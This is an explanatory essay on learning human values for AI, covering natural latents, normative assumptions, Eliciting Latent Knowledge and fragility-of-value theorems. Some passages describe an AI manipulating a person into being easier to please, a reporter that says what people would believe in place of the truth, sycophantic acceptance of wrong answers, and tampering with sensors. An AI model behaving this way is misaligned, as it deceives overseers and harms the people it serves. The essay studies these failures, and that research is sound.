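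However, such a model has to predict how people talk about wants, which is one of the proxies that worried Wentworth. Millidge's evidence has this problem. An early version of ChatGPT would write a heroic song about one leading American politician but not about a rival. Millidge doubted that its training had included examples like these, and inferred that the model had generalised from a broad sense of good and bad. It could equally have generalised from a sense of what its trainers would approve of.

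Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's innate reward circuits, doubts that words are so important, because people can value one meaning of a word and not another, and they sometimes struggle to say what they value. Millidge answered that "linguistic" referred to abstract representations in the brain, which mostly correspond to language. That claim is more plausible, but it weakens the case for looking for values in text, because a language model learns only from what people put into words.

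Another commenter warned that an AI that learns from the verbal part of the mind may pick up ideas that spread easily and social norms, but miss some of what people care about. Language can also make desires look more definite than they are. In Dennett's example, a waiter asks a diner who has ordered baked beans how many they want, though the diner may have no number in mind.

The phrase "alignment by default" now has a second meaning. A Cosmos Institute essay, *Alignment By Default?*, uses it to mean that language models tend to do what people ask, and *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* argues that alignment is basically happening because current AIs are "really nice and somewhat naive". This good behaviour could come from a variable for values or from a variable for approval.

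### What the driver might look like inside a model

Suppose a network has to predict 50 safety habits, such as wearing a seat belt, slowing down on ice and replacing brake pads, for each of 1,000 drivers. It could store every habit separately, which takes 50,000 numbers. If the habits tend to occur together, it could predict them nearly as well with one number per driver and one weight per habit, or 1,050 numbers. Limited capacity therefore favours a shared variable, as Wentworth expects.

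But the shared variable might not represent a want. Drivers who buckle up and replace their brake pads may care more about staying alive, believe roads are more dangerous, or be better organised. If these usually occur together in the data, a single variable for "cautious driver" predicts about as well as three separate ones. Training will tend to separate them only if the data include enough cases where one changes without the others, such as a driver who reads about a crash on a back road and changes only their beliefs about that road.

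A want also combines with beliefs in a distinctive way. In the earlier example based on de Font-Reaulx's formula, doubling the value that the driver puts on their life would raise the value of wearing the belt from 90 cents a trip to $1.90. But if the driver thinks that the belt is useless, the doubling changes nothing. An engineer who finds a promising variable could therefore raise it artificially and see which of the network's forecasts change. In idealised form, the results would be:

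| What the variable stands for | Wears a belt they think works | Wears a belt they think is useless | Replaces brake pads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of buckling up | More often | More often | No change |
| General caution | More often | More often | Sooner |
| Wish to stay alive | More often | No change | Sooner |
| What the driver says about safety | No change | No change | No change |

Raising the last variable would change only the forecasts of the driver's remarks. To distinguish this variable from the wish to stay alive, the engineer needs forecasts of what the driver does when nobody can see or hear. Data that come mostly from conversations may contain few examples of such behavior.

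Observing the network's forecasts without changing anything inside it would be less informative. Suppose the network correctly predicts that a driver will start wearing a seat belt after learning that seat belts save lives on back roads. It may have combined what the driver wants with the driver's new belief, or it may have learned from other drivers that this kind of news changes people's habits.

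A variable that behaves like a want would be good evidence that the network represents more than behaviour, but it might not represent something the person values. A variable for Bob's cigarette craving would pass the same test. If the engineer raised it, the network would predict that Bob smokes more, but only if he believes the cigarettes contain nicotine.

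## Would an AI's latent variables match the things people care about?

An engineer who had found a variable for wanting would still need to know what the person wants. The driver wants to stay alive, and wants their children to be happy and perhaps the old oak by the road to stay standing. Children, happiness and oaks are latent variables in the driver's world model, but an AI's world model may have different ones.

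*The Pointers Problem* is about what in the AI's model, or in the world, corresponds to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "corresponds" means here. In 2020, Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment. He borrowed the name from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher.

### Values about things nobody sees

An AI might try to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is under way in a distant country. Usually the pictures don't show it, and the person ranks the world as highly as a peaceful one. Occasionally the pictures include news footage of mass graves, and the person ranks the world low. The AI may conclude that the person mainly wants to keep mass graves out of the news.

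Wentworth considers asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead. This would work for someone with unlimited computing power and an accurate world model who knew exactly where each action fitted into it. Real people can't predict all of an action's consequences, and some of their predictions are wrong. Some actions may not fit into their model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model.

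People also care about strangers they will never meet. Hardly anything we do affects one particular person in Mumbai, so our choices don't show how much we value that person's happiness. A mind much smaller than the world can still have values about all of it, because it can choose well by thinking only about the things its decision affects. If the total value of the world is a sum f(X₁) + f(X₂) + …, with one term for each thing we care about, and a decision affects only X₃, then we only have to compare f(X₃) under each option.

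We sometimes can't tell, even in hindsight, whether we got what we wanted. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. We would mind if they left our names off, but we might never find out. An AI trained on our satisfaction with the job would have no reason to do the engraving.

### When the valued thing does not exist

In all of these cases there is at least a fact for the AI to get right. There may be none in Wentworth's example of the person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, an AI that wants to help has two options, and both are bad:

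- It can plan with the person's world model. The value then makes sense, but the model is wrong about the world, so the plans may fail.
- It can plan with its own, better model. The plans may work, but the value is a function of something that this model does not contain.

Wentworth compares the second option to learning to imitate a text-search program without having any text. Steinhardt warned about misspecification in the designers' model of the person, which they can try to improve. Here the person's own model of the world is at fault, and designers can't choose that model.

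One could say that if there are no ghosts, nobody needs to worry about them, so Demski gives a harder example. Nearly everyone in a community tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and gives this as their reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering their relatives. An AI could still predict what these people would value after learning the truth, and act on those values. But the people might not trust their own reaction. They would eventually find something to believe, without regarding it as what they had really valued all along.

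A commenter replied that most values survive the loss of one concept. When we learn that ghosts aren't real, we set that variable to "false" wherever it appears and go on protecting our families, because few of our values depend on ghosts. This seems right for most of the mistakes people make. The driver who thinks the back road is harmless can learn otherwise from the accident figures and keep the same values. The reply is less convincing when many other values depend on the concept, as in Demski's community, though such cases may be rare.

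Another commenter pointed out that people who light incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because they like incense. An AI that stopped them because ghosts don't exist could be making a mistake. So the ghost example also raises the earlier problem of identifying values from behaviour.

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* thought it left out an important fact, that people learn. People have a range of hypotheses rather than one fixed world model, and their values have to make sense under all of them. In the reviewer's formal version, a person's values depend on the states of a loose core model, and each detailed hypothesis comes with a map from its states back to the core states. A person can then replace everything they believe about the biology of trees and still care about trees. But the core never changes, so it has to be loose enough to fit whatever turns out to be true.

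### Depression as one thing or many

Demski also distinguishes the mismatch between concepts from three problems that are easy to confuse with it. People lack the processing power to evaluate their own values fully, which causes much of the trouble with the pictures of possible worlds. Their behaviour isn't enough to identify their values. And an AI told to satisfy people's values might change those values to make them easier to satisfy.

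Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, although people talk about it as one hidden condition that produces various symptoms. An AI that modeled all the links between these problems, but had no variable for depression, could probably treat patients better than we can. However, "reduce depression" would refer to nothing in its model. The AI should neither persuade people that depression has been cured nor fall back on our cruder model and treat patients less well.

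Wentworth sees matching an AI's latent variables to the things people care about as translating between two languages as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case we would want the AI to recognise this rather than use the least bad one.

Demski's alternative starts from what people believe about who knows best. A psychiatrist might have studied philosophy and won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression that led to better treatments. We might then trust this person's judgement of how depressed someone is more than our own, even without understanding the theory. Similarly, an AI could pursue our values using whichever models we believe most accurately track the things we care about. The AI's estimates would have to track the truth as we conceive of it. If they only had to agree with *our* estimates, the AI could do well by fooling us.

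This lets the AI have better concepts than ours while still respecting what we meant. But it depends on people judging well which models to trust. We trust the psychiatrist partly because other experts have checked the theory and patients have recovered, and there may be no comparable record for an AI that reasons in unfamiliar ways.

### When two models must share a variable

Translation would be easier if any good model had to contain certain concepts. There is some evidence that concepts converge. For instance, babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could refer to. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when concepts are guaranteed to match.

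Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of everything they might observe there, but their models may contain quite different latent variables. The theorem uses two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- *Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so that P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ). Everything the two parts have in common goes through Λ.
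- *Redundancy* means that each part is enough to determine Λ by itself, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is nearly one. We can measure it in any small region, and once we know it, the exact motion of the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about the molecules in a distant region.

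Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's latent and Bob's latent both satisfy mediation, as they would if each model fully explained how X₁ and X₂ are related. The theorem states that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. Both directions have short proofs in the exact case.

Naturality is enough. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Alice's latent, so they always equal each other. A quantity can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it never varies, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's.

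Alice's guarantee requires the redundancy condition. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ satisfies mediation. Once we know X₁, observing X₂ can't tell us anything more about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

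*Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains how this could help researchers interpret a neural network. In its example, Alice thinks a list of numbers comes from rolling a biased die, while a network with messy internals predicts the same numbers. If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, perhaps along with other things. If the activations can instead be estimated from either hundred alone, the bias must contain nearly all the information in them. Activations that pass both tests contain approximately the same information as the bias.

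### Two batches of coin flips

Few things in the world satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors, measured in bits. The mediation error is the KL divergence between the real probabilities and those that mediation would imply. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about a latent that remains after seeing only one of the two parts. If one latent satisfies mediation with error ε_med, and another satisfies redundancy with error ε_red, then

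uncertainty about the redundant latent, given the mediating one ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In the worked example, Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which here means whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

1. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med = 0.
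2. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch usually has the same median, but not always, and leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first. So ε_red = 0.058.
3. The bias therefore determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

A rough estimate comes close to the 0.058. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That range covers 6% of the possible biases, and each leaves about one bit of uncertainty, so the average is 0.06 bits. The bound is somewhat loose. Only one of the two redundancy conditions has any error here, so a more careful proof halves the bound to 0.058, and a direct calculation gives about 0.04.

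Neither variable in this example is quite a natural latent. The median is nearly redundant but mediates poorly, because if both batches are mostly heads, knowing the exact number of heads in one still helps a lot in predicting the number in the other. The two counts share roughly three bits of information beyond what the median captures. The bias mediates perfectly, but no finite batch reveals its exact value. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth would be a compromise, with some error on both conditions.

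A person's wants are probably more like the bias, since behaviour gives evidence about their strength without fixing it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell have also studied a weaker condition for such cases, which requires only that once we have seen one part, the other adds no information about the latent. A commenter gives the example of a room's temperature, which affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. We can't tell the exact temperature from either one, but if both happen over about the same range of temperatures, we can tell from either whether the temperature is in that range.

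*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* argued in August 2025 that whenever a latent approximately meets the weaker condition, another latent, like that temperature range, approximately meets the stronger one. One step of the proof was invalid, and a new proof followed a year later. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on this result. The latent that the result guarantees may be much coarser than the original. For example, it may record whether someone cares about safety but not how much.

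### Could "what the driver wants" meet the conditions?

The things people want are often better candidates for latent variables than the wants themselves. Whether the driver is alive affects both their pulse and whether they answer the phone the next day. Once we know that they are alive, their pulse does little to predict whether they answer. An AI that explains why the two are correlated must therefore have something in its model that determines whether the driver is alive. A genocide also leaves evidence in more than one place, such as graves and names missing from a census. A good world model would represent it even if none of the pictures showed it.

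But an AI's latent variables can match the information in a concept without matching what someone values about it. Suppose a villager explains creaking floorboards and cold draughts as visits from a ghost. If either sign alone convinces the villager that the ghost has come, and nothing else links the two, then "the ghost is here" is a natural latent. The theorem guarantees that a good weather model will determine it, probably through a variable for windy nights. This translation preserves all the information in the villager's concept, but it doesn't help an AI that is supposed to make the ghost happy.

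The strength of the driver's wish to stay alive is a harder case. Let X₁ be the driver's seat-belt record and X₂ their repair bills. Suppose half of all drivers care a great deal about safety, and half are organised, independently of whether they care. Drivers who are both caring and organised wear a belt regularly and replace their brake pads on time. Other drivers do neither, and nothing else connects the two records. Then "caring *and* organised" is a natural latent, because a long record of either kind reveals it. Any model that explains the connection must contain this variable, but it doesn't need a separate one for caring. Of the other three-quarters of drivers, one in three cares about safety but is disorganised, and nobody can tell which ones from these two records.

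To isolate how much drivers want safety, we would need to observe that want in two kinds of choice that have nothing else in common. These might be how much drivers pay for an extra airbag and how many minutes they will add to a trip when a navigation system offers a safer route. Both choices are put directly to the driver, so being organised matters little, and the seller or the system can state the risk, so false beliefs matter less. If caring about safety is all that the two kinds of choice share, then it mediates between them. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), a theoretical paper, uses a similar idea to recover hidden concepts by comparing sufficiently diverse classes of observations.

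Each record would also have to reveal the want on its own, and few people buy enough cars for their purchases to do that. People who distrust official risk figures might turn down both the airbag and the safer route, and the AI's variable would then mix distrust with not caring about safety. Slovic and colleagues found that people respond differently to single-trip and lifetime risks, which suggests that even the wording of the choices could matter.

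Even if an AI had a perfect natural latent for what the driver wants, someone would still have to tell it which end of the scale is good. A variable that is high when the driver wants to live contains the same information as one that is low, so if one is natural, so is the other. The theorem therefore can't rule out the reversed explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, in which the driver wants to die and keeps failing.

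The theorem also applies only where Alice and Bob make the same predictions. They don't have to agree about everything, so an AI can know far more than the driver does. But a driver who thinks nobody ever crashes on the back road disagrees with the AI about crashes there, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the concepts the driver uses to think about them. The theorem therefore helps least with people whose world models are badly wrong, for whom Wentworth's dilemma was most serious.

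A related theory by Sam Eisenstat allows for many overlapping latent variables. Demski's essay *Condensation* (2025) explains it by analogy with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so notes on those equations belong in a shared notebook with both tags. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organising the same answers have approximately matching notebooks.

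A set of notebooks fits the driver better than a single latent variable does. One notebook could cover caring about safety, with tags for belts, brakes and airbags, and another could cover being organised, with tags for belts, brakes and tax returns. However, in a perfect set, the answer to any one tagged question must be enough to work out what the notebook contains, so caring would still have to be readable from the belt record alone. Demski notes that nearly perfect arrangements don't always exist, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed.

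### From gases to monogamy

Coins, dice and gases are very unlike most of what people care about. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for reusing the same few examples, including gases, dogs, teacups and trees. They very rarely discuss anything like friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, though much of the debate is about whether an AI would share such concepts. The essay also criticizes them for connecting the mathematics to the examples too loosely.

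It proposes a standard list of concepts on which to try out each new piece of theory, much as programmers run a set of tests on new code. The list starts with things that map easily onto physics and becomes more abstract:

- balls in general, and one particular ball called Bluey
- oranges
- a sealed volume of ideal gas
- dogs in general, and one particular dog called Fido
- monogamy
- consciousness.

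The author limits the list to nouns and admits that it is probably far too short. The essay is a plan and does not yet work through any of the concepts mathematically. Wentworth and Lorell's expectations are compatible with the complaint. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that most everyday concepts will be more complicated structures built from several natural latents. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth adds that natural latents may show which variables belong in a high-level law, such as a gas law, but not how the law relates them. A list of the things the driver cares about would also not show how those things relate to each other.

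A commenter on *The Plan* doubts that harder concepts such as "love" and "humour" are natural for every kind of mind. They may be obvious categories for people because of how human minds work, and much less obvious to an AI that works differently. The commenter also thinks that how our values develop as we reflect on them depends on the kind of mind we have, so an AI could share our present concepts and still extend them in directions we would reject. Neither the theorem nor the examples so far settle this, since humour, unlike the temperature of a gas, may depend partly on the listener.

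Readers of *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggested more entries, and they discussed "honesty" the most. One reader gave the example of an ant trap, which deceives ants into carrying poison home as food. We wouldn't normally call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ourselves as communicating with ants, and the reader worried that a superintelligent AI might think of people the same way. Another reader argued that "honesty" has approval built into its meaning, just as "pest" has disapproval built in, which is why people hesitate to call a wartime ambush dishonest. If so, an AI would have to know what people approve of before it could apply the concept correctly, so it couldn't use the concept to learn what they approve of.

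## What must the designers specify in each design?

Designers of a separate layer have to supply normative assumptions, because any behaviour is consistent with any set of values. In a single model, nothing is labelled as the thing people care about, so designers have to supply a pointer to it. In both designs, people have to provide this information by writing it down or labelling examples.

### Telling errors from wants

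Stuart Armstrong, who proved the impossibility result with Mindermann, discusses several candidates in two essays. *Normative assumptions: regret* defines a normative assumption as anything that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same behaviour. Designers can build it into the prior or apply it as an extra update when the AI observes something. No observation can confirm the assumption, so Armstrong treats it as part of the definition of what a person values, and we can only ask whether we are happy with the values it gives us.

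One candidate is the judgements people share about one another's mistakes. Almost everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias, and hardly anyone thinks people value paying prices close to a random number. Adopting such judgements would let designers interpret the easier cases, such as a driver who reaches for the seat belt halfway down the road and had clearly forgotten it. People might not agree about a driver who says the trip is too short to bother.

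Another possible assumption is that regret is sincere. In Armstrong's example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone. If we assume they are sincere, we can infer that they prefer the sword. But this doesn't rule out a person who does everything backwards, and who wants the sword, tries to lie about it, and fails. We would also have to see them try to get the sword, preferably in several variants of the experiment. A preference for simple explanations, which was no help by itself, would then begin to favour the theory that they are rational.

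If the driver says "I wish I had buckled up" after a near miss, this assumption makes the remark evidence against the theory that they like going without a seat belt. But drivers may say the same thing to a police officer who is writing a ticket. Designers would have to describe when regret is genuine, and the more complicated that description gets, the less a preference for simplicity helps. Armstrong also warns against creating an AI that only minimises regret. Such an AI might stop the driver from finding out about near misses.

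*Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* considers defining human values by everything people say about their values, together with what they say about which of those statements to trust. The second kind of statement can be as unreliable as the first. A driver might claim to always buckle up on interstates, insist that this is true, and be wrong both times. Armstrong thinks the definition would be usable but would fail hideously in some edge cases.

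Designers could also start from logic. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but it isn't irrational to want cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch. We call a change of choice irrational when the reason for it doesn't matter, so the designers need a theory of which reasons don't matter. The wording of a statistic is a good candidate. If wording is irrelevant, people who respond differently to single-trip and lifetime versions of the same risk are making at least one mistake, but the assumption doesn't determine which response is wrong. It also doesn't determine whether skipping the seat belt on a short trip is a mistake, because a shorter trip really is less risky and the belt is just as annoying.

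Armstrong's last candidate in that essay is the stories people tell about themselves. Suppose a shopper offers more for an item in each of these cases:

- They have just heard a high random number.
- The seller has complimented them, where another seller insulted them.
- The same thing happens, and they know the whole exchange will be broadcast.

Armstrong calls the first case a bias, the last perfectly rational, and the middle one something in between. The behaviour is the same in all three, but we count strong emotions and public standing as sources of values and random numbers as noise. We also tend to dismiss small, isolated preferences as quirks. On this assumption, the driver's dislike of the strap would count for little against the wish to see their children grow up, but it would count for more if the driver thought of themselves as someone who refuses to be told what to wear. Armstrong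 suggests choosing the important emotions and stories first, training an AI to recognise them, and only then having it interpret large numbers of human answers.

### How much would they have to write?

A short assumption can pick out very complicated values. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a program that searches an agent's code for one component that scores histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. If the program finds both and can confirm that the agent works this way, it returns the first component as the reward function, which can be far longer than the program itself. Run on a human brain, the program would find no such components and return a reward of zero. Designers would therefore need a version with built-in assumptions about people, and nobody has written one.

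Armstrong's later research agenda would leave most of the inference to the AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people would still supply the assumptions, the definitions, and the methods for learning and combining preferences. The AI would work from "partial preferences", which *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* describes as simple comparisons, A over B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time.

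Designers also need to specify which ways of changing a person are acceptable. Armstrong and Mindermann show why in an appendix, and invented numbers can illustrate their argument. An AI is 99% sure that a driver's real values are the ones they have now, and gives a 1% chance that whatever they want after being manipulated is also a real value. Left alone, the driver gets 80 out of 100. The AI could instead make the driver very easy to please, which would score 100 by the new values and 79.9 by the old ones. The expected score from manipulation is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 79.9 = 80.1, so the AI manipulates the driver. If the driver makes mistakes, the AI has even more reason to take over, because it could also raise the score by the driver's present values.

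### Choosing a target in the world model

For the single-model design, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that if we could fully read an AI's world model, we could align the AI without understanding its plans or goals. The essay leaves open what the AI should be aligned to. Human values are one option, although people may be too confused and inconsistent for "their values" to refer to anything definite. Other options include the process by which people work out their values, willingness to accept correction, and doing what the person giving the order meant. In a car, for example, an AI that does what the driver meant would switch off the seat-belt chime when asked, but one that pursues the driver's values might leave it on.

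The essay expects capable AIs to keep what they know in one well-organised place, but says the evidence from language models is mixed. When researchers edited a model's stored fact about the Eiffel Tower to place it in Rome, the model talked about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. If a model's knowledge of the driver is scattered in the same way, there may be no single variable to point to.

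### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even plain facts are hard to read out of a network. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond.

1. A predictor takes some camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge the predicted videos, and a search finds actions that lead to videos they like.
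3. Some of those actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video still looks fine.
4. The predictor must represent the swap somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the video. Engineers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

The designers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also be honest in harder cases. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in training. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own variables for the diamond and puts them into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers when people are right, so training on those labels doesn't distinguish between them. If people mislabel a case, the human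 simulator scores better because it makes the same mistake.

Wentworth's worry about approval was similar, but it concerned labels that recorded the wrong thing, whereas this problem remains even when every label is correct. In the driver's case, the two readings might be "the belt is fastened" and "someone checking the buckle sensor would think the belt is fastened". They differ when a dummy clip is in the buckle, because the sensor then registers the belt as fastened when it isn't.

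Better labels help less than one might expect, because the reporter can learn to simulate a better-informed person. Suppose a person tampers with the camera by exploiting one of a hundred software flaws, then labels the result correctly. If the tamperer uses flaw 9 and an onlooker checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90, the onlooker sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this onlooker would fail in training, but one that simulates a more careful onlooker, who checks all hundred flaws, would pass. Christiano and colleagues make the same argument against relying on labellers with AI assistants. The reporter can simulate the best-informed person who could have produced the labels, and still fail when the AI uses something that this person doesn't understand.

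Training could also find the human simulator first because it is simpler. The simulator needs a model of how people reason, which stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. The direct translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's variables, which may be very unlike ours. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even counting the people in a room could require a long translation. The translator may also be slower if it has to read a large share of, say, ten trillion variables to answer one question.

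Speed is the more promising of the two, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. Engineers might therefore penalise reporters that are slow or that wait for the predicted video before answering. But sometimes what people will believe is settled before the facts are, as when a robber disables the camera first and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters for more varied answers, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

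Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases and haven't shown that training would find the human simulator. They consider it plausible at first sight that direct translation is the more natural solution. They also restrict themselves to questions with clear answers, which they think may be enough to define an acceptable goal. This excludes questions like "What does the driver want?" With a solution, designers could learn whether the belt is fastened, but they would still have to say why that is good.

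### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Lang and Forré's 2025 proposal, described earlier, addresses the problem by modelling what raters believe. No general solution has followed, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such a method may instead produce an agent that says whatever the evaluators would judge to be true. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but neither they nor the AI can observe sunshine directly, so no reward can depend on whether it was really sunny.

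The theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty, so such a method might still produce an honest agent most of the time. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that describes a language model's internal activations in ordinary words. Engineers could use such descriptions to check a reporter, if the descriptions are accurate.

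Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to make better use of flawed feedback by telling the model during training how reliable each evaluator is, then telling it after training that the evaluator is excellent. In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Training rewarded it for accepting wrong answers, by an amount that depended on how suggestible the evaluator was. After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. It accepted 21.6% when the training prompts described each evaluator and the test prompts described one who was not suggestible at all. Three of the nine training runs failed to improve.

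The method also made a model more even-handed about politics after training on slanted articles, raising its score from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model had scored 82% before this training. These results are encouraging for a method that needs few resources, but the researchers knew how each evaluator was biased and could describe the bias in the prompt. In the diamond example, nobody knows which videos have fooled people.

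### Describing values in words

With a language model, designers can write what they want in English, which takes less work. The instruction "Help the driver stay alive, and don't treat forgetting as a preference" supplies both a pointer and a normative assumption. The designers rely on the model to understand it.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the *value-loading problem* of getting an AI to pursue a human value as its final goal. Nobody then knew how to define even "happiness" in computer code. JD Pressman argued in 2025 that this problem has basically been solved, because language models contain a good representation of human value judgements and can act on it. A 2026 reply accepted that models understand human values fairly well and usually favour them. But people can still write prompts that make models abandon those values, so a model that understands human values may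 not reliably act on them.

Pressman responded that "solved" was probably an overstatement. Pressman's main point was that we now have a usable description of human values, where before we had none, and that other parts of a system could keep its behaviour in line with that description. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seemed to, since both accept that the description exists and that today's models can stray from it. With a good description, the designers have much less to write, but they still need training that makes the model follow it. If that training relies on human feedback, the model may learn to follow the description as the raters would apply it.

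OpenAI's Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, is a current example of values specified in words. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) organises the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Under the spec, models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and treat people's instructions as usually the clearest signal of what they value.

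That last clause is a normative assumption. It settles what to do when a driver asks for a quieter chime, though "ordinarily" allows exceptions. If the driver asks to disable the chime altogether, faithfulness and human agency seem to favour disabling it, while care and harm minimization seem to favour at least a warning. The designers have left the model to weigh these values.

### How exact must the specification be?

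In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how close an AI's values must be to ours before it is safe to let the AI optimise without limit. They call the AI's values *catastrophic* if the expected value of the result to people always falls to the lowest possible level as the AI's power to optimise grows.

Their first theorem covers a world with finitely many states, in which people and the AI each give every state a score from 0 to 1. If people consider no state perfect, a single wrong score can be catastrophic. In the paper's example, an AI controls two railway switches:

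| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is right about three states out of four but causes a crash. In a larger world, an even smaller share of errors can cause a failure. A car with 20 on-off settings has 1,048,576 configurations, and an AI could agree with the driver about more than 99.9999% of them while giving its top score to a fatal one. If people consider some states perfect and give at least three different scores overall, the AI has to be wrong about all of the perfect states and one more for this to happen, which allows the designers a few more errors.

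The second theorem covers worlds that vary continuously, where the AI's scores may differ from ours by a small tolerance almost everywhere and by a lot in a small region. Some catastrophic scoring passes the designers' test no matter how small they make the tolerance and the region. The proof adds a thin spike to the human scores at the state people like least.

In the third setting, the AI cares about everything people care about and gets only the trade-offs wrong. Suppose that beyond some point, making a car safer makes it less comfortable. The AI will choose a car that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in the other. But among those cars, it could choose the one the driver likes least, perhaps a very comfortable car with no seat belts. Cross and colleagues prove that for any of those cars, there is an AI of this kind that would choose it. The worst outcome of all is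 possible only if the range of feasible cars has an unusual shape.

These theorems show that dangerous errors exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues say their thin spike is not a natural thing for a network to learn. The results also depend on strong optimisation. If the railway AI starts with all four outcomes equally likely and follows a Boltzmann rule, the expected value to people is 0.50 with no optimisation, 0.49 at strength 1, 0.26 at 10 and less than 0.01 at 50.

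The paper therefore recommends designs such as *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions. With the car's million configurations, a quantilizer that used the top 1% would pick the one fatal configuration about once in 10,000 tries. The designers could also inspect the AI's chosen configuration before building it, and they would catch the error unless the configuration looked safe.

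### What each design needs

| | Separate layer | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | A rationality model, and assumptions that separate errors from wants | A choice of target, such as the driver's values or the driver's instructions |
| Labelled by people | Examples of mistakes, genuine regret and sincere statements | Answers to questions that people can answer with confidence |
| What the labels leave open | Whose judgement to use when people disagree | Whether the reporter gives the truth or what people would believe |
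| What plain language can replace | Formal definitions of error and bias | Some of the search for the right variable |
| What strong optimisation can exploit | Errors in the inferred reward function | Errors in the chosen variable or in reading it |
| The open question about the driver | Is "it's only a short drive" a reason or an excuse? | Which variable means "alive", and which means "looks safe"? |

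## What do probes find inside language models?

If a network has one variable for "alive" and another for "looks safe", engineers have to find them among thousands of unlabelled activations, and they usually look with probes. Many recent studies have trained probes to read out something called "value" or "preference". Those words cover four different quantities:

- what raters prefer, such as which of two chatbot replies about seat belts a rater picks
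- what people value, such as getting home alive
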